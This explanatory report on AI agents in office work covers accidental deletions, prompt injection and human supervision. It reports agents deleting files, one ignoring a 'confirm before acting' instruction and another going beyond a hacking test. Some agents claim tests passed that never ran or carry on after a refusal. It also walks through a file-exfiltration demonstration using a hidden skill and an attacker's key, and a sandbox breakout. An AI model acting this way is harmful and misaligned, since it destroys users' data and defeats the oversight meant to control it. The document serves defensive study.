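| What researchers counted | Model | Rate |
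|---|---|---|
| Destructive behaviour in Claude Code, after a prepared opening | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| The same | Claude Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Runs of a hacking test with unsanctioned actions | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
| Model outputs that got around a restriction, found by monitoring | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 0.01% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation. In the Claude Code test, the testers wrote the opening of the model's output and let the model continue. The result is therefore useful for comparing the two models, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 destroys something in nearly half of ordinary sessions. On another test, the notes give a total failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's failure rate was more than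 20 times higher on the Claude Code test.

The 21% comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. These conditions have little in common with those of office work such as preparing a consultant's expense report.

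The monitoring figure is probably closer to everyday work, but it counts single outputs rather than whole runs. If the rate were 0.01% and an agent produced 200 outputs per run, about 2% of runs would include at least one attempt to get around a restriction. The figure also leaves out accidental deletions and anything the monitor missed.

Anthropic's largest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins and nothing of similar or greater severity. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents cause accidents in office work, because the search was for serious incidents involving the internet. The transcripts also came largely from tests and training, where there may be no personal files to lose.

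None of these figures gives the share of ordinary office sessions in which an agent destroys something. Even a very low share could matter to a large employer. If 1,000 employees each gave an agent five jobs a day, and one job in 10,000 destroyed a file, the company would have an accident about every two days. The severity of each accident would depend mostly on whether the company could recover the file.

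### Copies and write limits

The simplest precaution is to give the agent a copy of the folder. If the agent deletes everything in the copy, the user loses only time. Baude could have done this with his notes, although he would have had to move the corrected versions back himself.

A copy protects the originals only if it is completely separate. The developer's test area looked like a copy, but its 614 links led to the originals. Copies are also awkward when several people are changing the same files, because someone has to merge the versions afterwards.

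Another precaution is to let the agent read widely but write only to named folders. The consultant's agent needs to read her receipts and bank statements but write only to a results folder. Cross argues that denying write access protects a file more reliably than telling the agent not to touch it. The September report supports this, since the developer had explicitly told Claude Code to leave the originals alone.

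The limit is stronger if the operating system enforces it, because it then applies to a file's real location, so a link to a protected folder doesn't open that folder. A harness that only checks the path written in a command could miss the link. Marking single files as read-only is weaker still, because on Macs and Linux computers, permission to delete a file normally comes from the folder that contains it. An agent that can write to the folder can therefore delete a read-only file in it.

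Write limits can't protect files that the agent has to change. To reorganise a desktop, an agent needs permission to move the files on it, which usually includes permission to delete them. After the accident, Davidov advised keeping Cowork away from "anything that is hard to repair".

### Version history and backups

Baude could recover his files because Dropbox keeps earlier versions on its own computers, where a command on his laptop could not delete them. The git history in the September case was on the same computer as the working files and was lost with them. Cross also mentions a report that a coding agent came across an access token while fixing a test system, then deleted the live data and backups of a company called PocketOS.

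An online folder that only syncs files between devices is not a backup, because the service copies a deletion to all of them. Services with a version history usually keep old versions for a limited time. The owner of a missing syllabus will notice within days and can still restore it, but if an agent overwrites an amount in last year's accounts, nobody may look at it until the audit, when the old version may be gone.

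Recovery also becomes less certain if the agent can log in to the backup. Claude asked Baude whether it should try the Dropbox recovery itself. An agent with enough access to restore old versions may also have enough to erase them, so it is safer for a person to restore them.

### Previews and confirmation

A preview lists the changes before the agent makes them. For a folder of photographs, it could show each old name beside the new one, so the user could see whether two pictures would get the same name and one would replace the other. Sometimes a count of the affected files is enough. A developer who expected to lose 7,300 files would probably have stopped if a preview had shown that 55,550 would be deleted.

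The list has to come from the disk, not from the model's description of its plan. Davidov might well have approved removing a folder described as empty, but a program that listed the folder's contents would have shown him the photographs. A preview can also go out of date if files change before the agent acts on it.

Asking for confirmation before each deletion gives the user a last chance to object, but only if the harness enforces it. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher, was using an agent that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. She told it to "confirm before acting" on her email. According to Gizmodo, the agent began deleting her inbox anyway and ignored her messages telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent later acknowledged that it remembered her instruction and had violated it.

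An instruction like Yue's is only text in the context window, so the model may fail to follow it, or a summary may drop it, as happened in the inbox tests by Wang and colleagues. A harness can instead hold back the delete command until the user clicks a button. But a harness that recognises "rm" may still miss a deletion inside a Python script, because the only command it receives is the one that runs the script. People who get too many approval requests also start approving them without reading.

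An agent can ask for confirmation less often if its deletions are reversible. It can move unwanted files to a holding folder, which the user can empty a month later. The harness should still block permanent deletion, because the agent might not follow an instruction to use the folder.

A copy or backup can't undo a sent email or a submitted form, so the agent can prepare these as drafts for the user to review and send. The consultant, for example, would read the request for a missing invoice and send it to the hotel herself.

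## Hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Agents deleted Baude's syllabus and Davidov's photographs by accident. An outsider can also deliberately make an agent do harm by placing instructions in something the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. The invented receipt containing an instruction to forward a folder was an example.

### One stream of text

A model has more trouble than a person telling where an instruction came from, because it gets the user's request and the contents of every file the agent opens in one long prompt. Harnesses label which text came from the user and which from a file, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to follow them. It has only learned in training to give some parts of the prompt more weight than others.

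Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a box meant for a surname, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command to the database separately from the typed text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from other text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

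Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because users often want an agent to follow some of them. The consultant's agent should probably comply if her accountant writes "please list hotels and meals separately", but not if a hotel's invoice contains a request for the guest's bank statements. Both requests come from someone other than the user, so the agent has to judge which one she would agree to, and an attacker only has to write a request that the model misjudges.

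### Why office work is exposed

Office workers spend much of their time reading what other people send them. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to an agent that reads that inbox, and anyone can send an invoice or publish a web page. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report it published with the model in September 2026, notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them.

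The user may have no chance to notice the instructions. A document can contain text that is too small to see or the same colour as the page, and a script that extracts the document's text will still pick it up. The consultant may also never open most of the 200 documents her agent reads.

Downloaded skills are riskier than ordinary documents because an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions. Tools from other suppliers carry a similar risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that a tool running on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

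Some of the methods that keep agents working for hours also help an attack spread. If a hostile instruction gets into an agent's saved notes, the agent reads it again in every later session. A sub-agent can protect the lead agent by reading a suspicious document and passing on only the facts. But if the sub-agent also passes on a hostile instruction, the lead agent may trust that instruction more because it now comes from another agent in the same system rather than from an outside document.

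### What a thief needs

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails.

| Task | Private data | Text from strangers | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an expense report, with no internet access | Bank statements | Invoices | None |
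| Answering email | The whole inbox | Any new message | Replies |
| Comparing hotel prices online, starting from an empty folder | None | Web pages | Web requests |

Only the email task meets the whole condition, but small changes can make the others meet it too. The consultant's agent needed internet access to install a text reader for her scanned receipts. If she makes that access unrestricted, the expense report becomes as exposed as the email task. The hotel search becomes exposed if she connects her calendar so that the agent can find free dates.

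An agent can send data out by requesting a web page, because the address it requests can contain text. The agent could put an account number at the end of an address, and the website's owner would see it in the record of visits. Willison adds that loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, can send data out in the same way.

The condition covers data theft but not other kinds of harm. A hidden line in an invoice could make an agent enter the wrong bank account for a payment, or delete files, without sending any data out. The condition also identifies when data theft is possible, but not how likely it is. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three properties. The best models have since become much harder to trick, though an attacker may still succeed.

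### A theft demonstration in Cowork

Two days after Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration that met all three parts of the condition. A user connects a folder of property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploads a Word document found online, presented as a skill for analysing property, and asks Cowork to apply it. Claude follows instructions hidden in the document and sends the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user to approve the transfer.

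Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every internet address, but it had to allow Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork used it to upload the file to that account.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a test with a different document, it also got Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to send out customer records. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to publicise them, but Anthropic later confirmed how this attack works. Neither company reported a real victim.

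The weakness was older than Cowork. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chatbot and reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but did not fix it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* dates his report to October. After PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic first stressed users' responsibility, then confirmed that it planned to update the virtual machine.

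When Anthropic launched Cowork, it advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might be signs of prompt injection. Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The demonstration supports his objection, since the only visible sign was a shell command that the user would have had to expand and understand.

In its May account of the attack, Anthropic says that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data was still exfiltrated. As a fix, a program inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted addresses as a list of safe destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function of the service at that address.

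### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts, because an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an early example from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The model therefore seems to have resisted some attacks consistently, while others succeeded if repeated enough times.

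Newer models do much better. Gray Swan now has a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports these rates from September.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

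The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

A low success rate for known attacks can make an agent seem safer than it is. When Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate had risen to 4.8%, probably mostly because Anthropic's results now included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

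Anthropic therefore also tests its models against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failed attacks. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without extra safeguards. The main safeguard is a *probe*, which checks what a tool returns for hostile instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test ran in Cowork and used a fixed set of attacks instead of the automated attacker. Its safeguards included a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

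| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios breached without safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing in Cowork | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a desktop through the screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Programming | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Programming, with a stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The browser test is the closest to office work, and its result is the most encouraging. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1. Even with adapted attacks, finding no breaches in 110 scenarios would not rule out a true breach rate of almost 3%.

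The programming results are worse than what most users would face, because the stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's details and risks discovery with every attempt. The safeguards reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%.

All the attacks that succeeded without probes were on requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a filter that sends requests related to hacking to that model instead of Fable 5.1, and it sent about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the filter made the product more vulnerable to hidden instructions.

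Models have quickly become better at resisting hidden instructions in screen-based work. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. In a similar test, attacks breached Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests on its own models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models from several companies on office tasks adapted from GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attackers try to steal data, lock up files for ransom or change systems without permission. With five tries per test, attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 10.0%. They succeeded 50.0% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 91.4% against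 xAI's Grok 4.5, the highest rate of any model tested.

The margins of error are about four points for both Astra and Fable 5.2, so the test doesn't show which is safer. The much larger gap between them and Grok 4.5 matters more to someone choosing a model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high rates, just as Anthropic has one in low rates. The risk in ordinary office work could be lower than either company's figures because most documents contain no attack.

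An attack that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile for an attacker who sends the same message to many people. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for attacks hidden in outside content. If the remaining 2.87% succeeded in practice, an email that reached 1,000 such agents would work on about 29 of them. Willison made the same point in 2025 about products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, calling 95% a failing grade in web security.

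### Limits around the agent

*Containment* limits what an agent can reach, whatever the model outputs. The main methods are virtual machines, limits on folder access, lists of permitted network addresses, and keeping credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) outside the sandbox.

A virtual machine keeps a hostile program away from the rest of the user's computer, but it doesn't cover everything an agent does. Pluto Security quotes Anthropic's warning that when Claude operates the screen, it works on the "actual desktop and apps".

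The virtual machine can have flaws too. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public record of AI incidents, describes a breakout in July that used a known vulnerability. The breakout gave access to files on the user's Mac, including login keys, and exposed about 500,000 users before Anthropic addressed it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable and that its own additions had failed. The July breakout suggests that the standard software also needs watching.

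Isolation also makes a product less reliable and harder to monitor. At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can collect records of that activity, but only afterward.

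When Cowork runs in the cloud, each session gets a new sandbox that is destroyed when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. A program that escaped the sandbox would reach Anthropic's servers instead of the user's laptop. But users have to let Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

Limiting which folders the agent can read reduces the private data an attacker can steal, but everything in a connected folder remains exposed, as the loan estimate was in PromptArmor's demonstration. With narrower access, the agent will also more often lack something it needs, such as a contract the consultant saved elsewhere.

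A list of permitted addresses limits where the agent's programs can send data. In Cowork's cloud version, all traffic passes through a checkpoint outside the sandbox, and the agent's programs can't change or bypass it. For large organisations, network access is off by default. With that setting, the consultant's agent couldn't install its text reader or look up an exchange rate from a script. She could permit only the site that supplies the text reader, but any site she adds may have functions she hasn't considered. If she permits a file-sharing service so that the agent can fetch her receipts, a hidden instruction might make the agent upload them to someone else's account on the same service.

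Credentials kept outside the sandbox can't leak from it. When Claude reads a user's email in a cloud session, Anthropic's server connects using the user's token, which never enters the sandbox. The sandbox holds only temporary tokens that expire within hours. An attacker therefore can't copy the email token and use it for months. But during the session, the agent can still do whatever the connection allows, which may include forwarding messages. The agent's scripts also can't log in to a service directly, so the agent can use only the functions the connection offers.

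These limits don't always make an agent less useful. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that blocked the network by default, the agent could run most commands without asking users, which cut approval requests by 84%.

### Training compared with containment

Training a model to resist hostile instructions makes an attack less likely to work, while containment reduces the damage if it does. Training has the large practical advantage of protecting the agent wherever it works, including on the user's own screen, without any setup by the user. But it can't guarantee protection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

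A model may also have no reason to suspect an instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The prompt included routine set-up steps and an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. The employee gave it to Claude Code, which sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Better training against hidden instructions would hardly have helped, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could access would have prevented this.

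Containment fails when the harmful action is one that the job requires. An agent that answers customers' email must be able to read past correspondence and send replies. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to reveal the discount a competitor received. The agent can leak it in an ordinary reply, through a permitted service and with valid credentials. Restricting the agent to answering people who have already written in wouldn't help, because the attacker is one of them. The remaining automatic protections are the model's own resistance to such instructions and the filters that check what it reads and does.

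## How people supervise agents that work for hours

A person can catch mistakes that models and filters miss, such as a plan based on the wrong tax year. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, more than anyone can examine, so part of supervising it is choosing when to look.

### Four forms of supervision

People can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan before the work starts, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work.

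| Form of supervision | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A deletion or payment that is plainly wrong | Harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent that is stuck or going the wrong way | Anything that happens quickly or while nobody is watching |
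| Reviewing the finished work | Wrong totals and missing parts | Side effects elsewhere, and silent errors that look normal |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar set of supervision methods among software developers, except that it includes setting limits beforehand instead of approving single actions.

A person who approves each action can stop a deletion or payment before it happens, but sees only one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. Later, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so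 someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

People who refuse an agent's requests can't always tell whether it is complying. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking and carried on with the work another way, which left the developer unsure whether it was still respecting the refusals.

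A plan is a good place to catch a misunderstanding because correcting it there takes almost no work. Users also seem to read plans more critically than requests to take a single action. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of action requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

But an agent may not follow the plan. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This was not necessarily a fault, since developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when it had strayed further from its plan. An approved plan is therefore weak evidence of what an agent did, even when the work turns out well.

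Watching an agent work lets a person correct it before it has wasted an hour. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues that allowed more than one answer, 69.2% of the 107 software practitioners who answered the question said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits beforehand. Watching works only while someone is there, and William Baude was at lunch when Claude deleted his lecture notes.

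Reviewing finished work is the easiest kind of supervision to fit into a working day, but people often start with the agent's own report. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, these reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since half the sessions had 59 actions or more and a typical report made four claims. But some of the claims were unsupported. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, though it had never run any. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done.

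People can look at an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 36 people as they did programming tasks with an agent. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent errors and remained highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others saw evidence of the error but misread it.

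Showing people more detail about an agent's work may not help them supervise it. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Checking the agent's work against a control total, such as a bank balance, is probably more useful than reading the list again.

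### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. A software developer told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". About a third of the practitioners in the survey said they had become less careful over time.

Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

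In one test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

About five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue wasn't the main problem, though it made people much worse at spotting the command. The testers may have been less careful than usual because the test environment put none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check.

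In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description of each action refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Reviewing requests was their only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, people approve requests while thinking about something else, and nearly all of them are harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. More approval requests can therefore make oversight worse. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but with 300, may approve the one dangerous action out of habit.

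Many users turn off approval requests. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

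The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

Automatic approval is risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests per session.

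### Automated review

In *automated review*, a second model checks an agent's actions before the harness carries them out. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a feature in March. In August the feature became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

The harness allows low-risk actions, such as reading a file, without a check. For other actions, the reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If the first decision is to block, the model reviews the action again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a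 row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

The error rates below depend heavily on the test. All but the last come from Anthropic. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the last one, from a separate test with deliberately ambiguous requests.

| What the reviewing model checked | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
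| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, as shown to the paid testers | Missed 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 ambiguous situations | Missed 81% |

With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 60 checked actions has about a one-in-five chance of at least one unnecessary block. Such a block is a small nuisance if the agent can find another way. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

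In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same problem arises in office work when the consultant asks her agent to "tidy up" a folder, which may or may not include deleting files. Such ambiguity probably also explains much of the 81%, because the reviewing model has to guess what the user would allow.

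Automated review caught far more of the planted commands than people did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

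A reviewing model can also create work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that checked other models' output. When the reviewers received a detailed account of how the work was done, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct work they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 pieces of work, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a person has to investigate every alarm, the reviewer could take more time than it saves.

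### Who decides what

Even without approving each action, users make many of the decisions in a session. In the study that sorted Claude Code sessions by kind of work, Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

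In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions. The number of actions per prompt fell to about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and rose to 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

The study also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is separate from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

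Sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time with novices and 28–33% of the time with users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the session achieved what the user wanted and contained firm evidence of it, such as a passed test, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. At least partial success was more common, at 77% of sessions with novices and 91–92% with users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deeper expertise added little.

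When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. A user's profession mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

These results have a serious weakness, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make a competent user look like a novice. The researchers compared sessions of similar value and type, which reduces some other differences but doesn't fix this problem.

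"Verified success" also suits programming better than office work. A memo has no test to pass, so a good one may count as verified only if the user writes that it is what they wanted. And nobody checked what happened afterwards, so a confirmed result could still contain an unnoticed error.

### Approving commands one cannot read

The consultant knows which expenses are hers and how her accountant wants them sorted, so she can judge a plan and find mistakes in a workbook. But if her agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", she can't tell from the request whether the script installs a text reader or deletes her receipts, and approving it lets the whole script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses this command as an example. In 31 of its 290 reports, the user had received a request that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

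Programmers can read an agent's script and test the finished software. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Office workers may therefore have more trouble than programmers checking both the commands an agent runs and the results.

Harnesses can help by describing actions better. Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of approval request, each with 20 volunteers, on tasks involving email, documents and purchasing.

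| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

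In the auditor example, the last version showed reviewers that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice records, which they could compare with the user's instruction to send only totals. Most of the improvement across the four versions came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, and even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

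People can approve actions they didn't ask for even when an agent's requests are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, even though every request was in everyday words. About a third let the agent read private messages.

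Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly nine in ten people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. A person who approves an extra action may not have noticed that it was extra, or may like the idea.

### Several agents at once

Supervision takes more time when one person runs several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week they studied, only 10.7% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at most one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

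In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 seconds for the most effective requests and 16 seconds for the shortest. If each agent asks for approval 20 times an hour, a supervisor would spend 11 minutes of every hour on each agent at the first speed and about five at the second.

| Agents running | Approval time per hour at 16 seconds each | Approval time per hour at 33 seconds each |
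|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 10 | 53 minutes | 110 minutes |

Someone who reads the fuller requests can barely keep up with five agents and has no time for other work. With the shorter requests, they could supervise ten, but the people in that study who took 16 seconds approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

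The calculation is also optimistic because it leaves out the effort of switching between jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person approving actions has to remember the agent's goal, what it has done so far and where it is in its plan. A person supervising five agents has to remember this for five jobs.

Reviewing only finished work reduces the interruptions, but checking time still limits how many agents one person can supervise. If an agent needs 40 minutes to make an expense workbook and the consultant needs 15 to check it, she can keep up with two agents. Three would produce workbooks faster than she could check them. If a new model cuts the agent's time to 20 minutes, she can keep up with only one. Faster agents therefore don't help her finish more work unless checking becomes faster too.

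### Asking more often or limiting access

People disagree about how often an agent should ask for approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that high-impact actions should generally require a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval, while low-risk ones may need only a log and a later check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says major agent platforms have arrived at a similar design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person the relevant information and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

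The best reason for an agent to ask the user before acting is that its access limits may permit something the user doesn't want, such as sending the auditor a particular file.

Others prefer to set firm limits on what the agent can reach and be interrupted less while it works within them. One practitioner surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene when it matters. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents interrupt less, but approval fatigue is also well documented outside the company.

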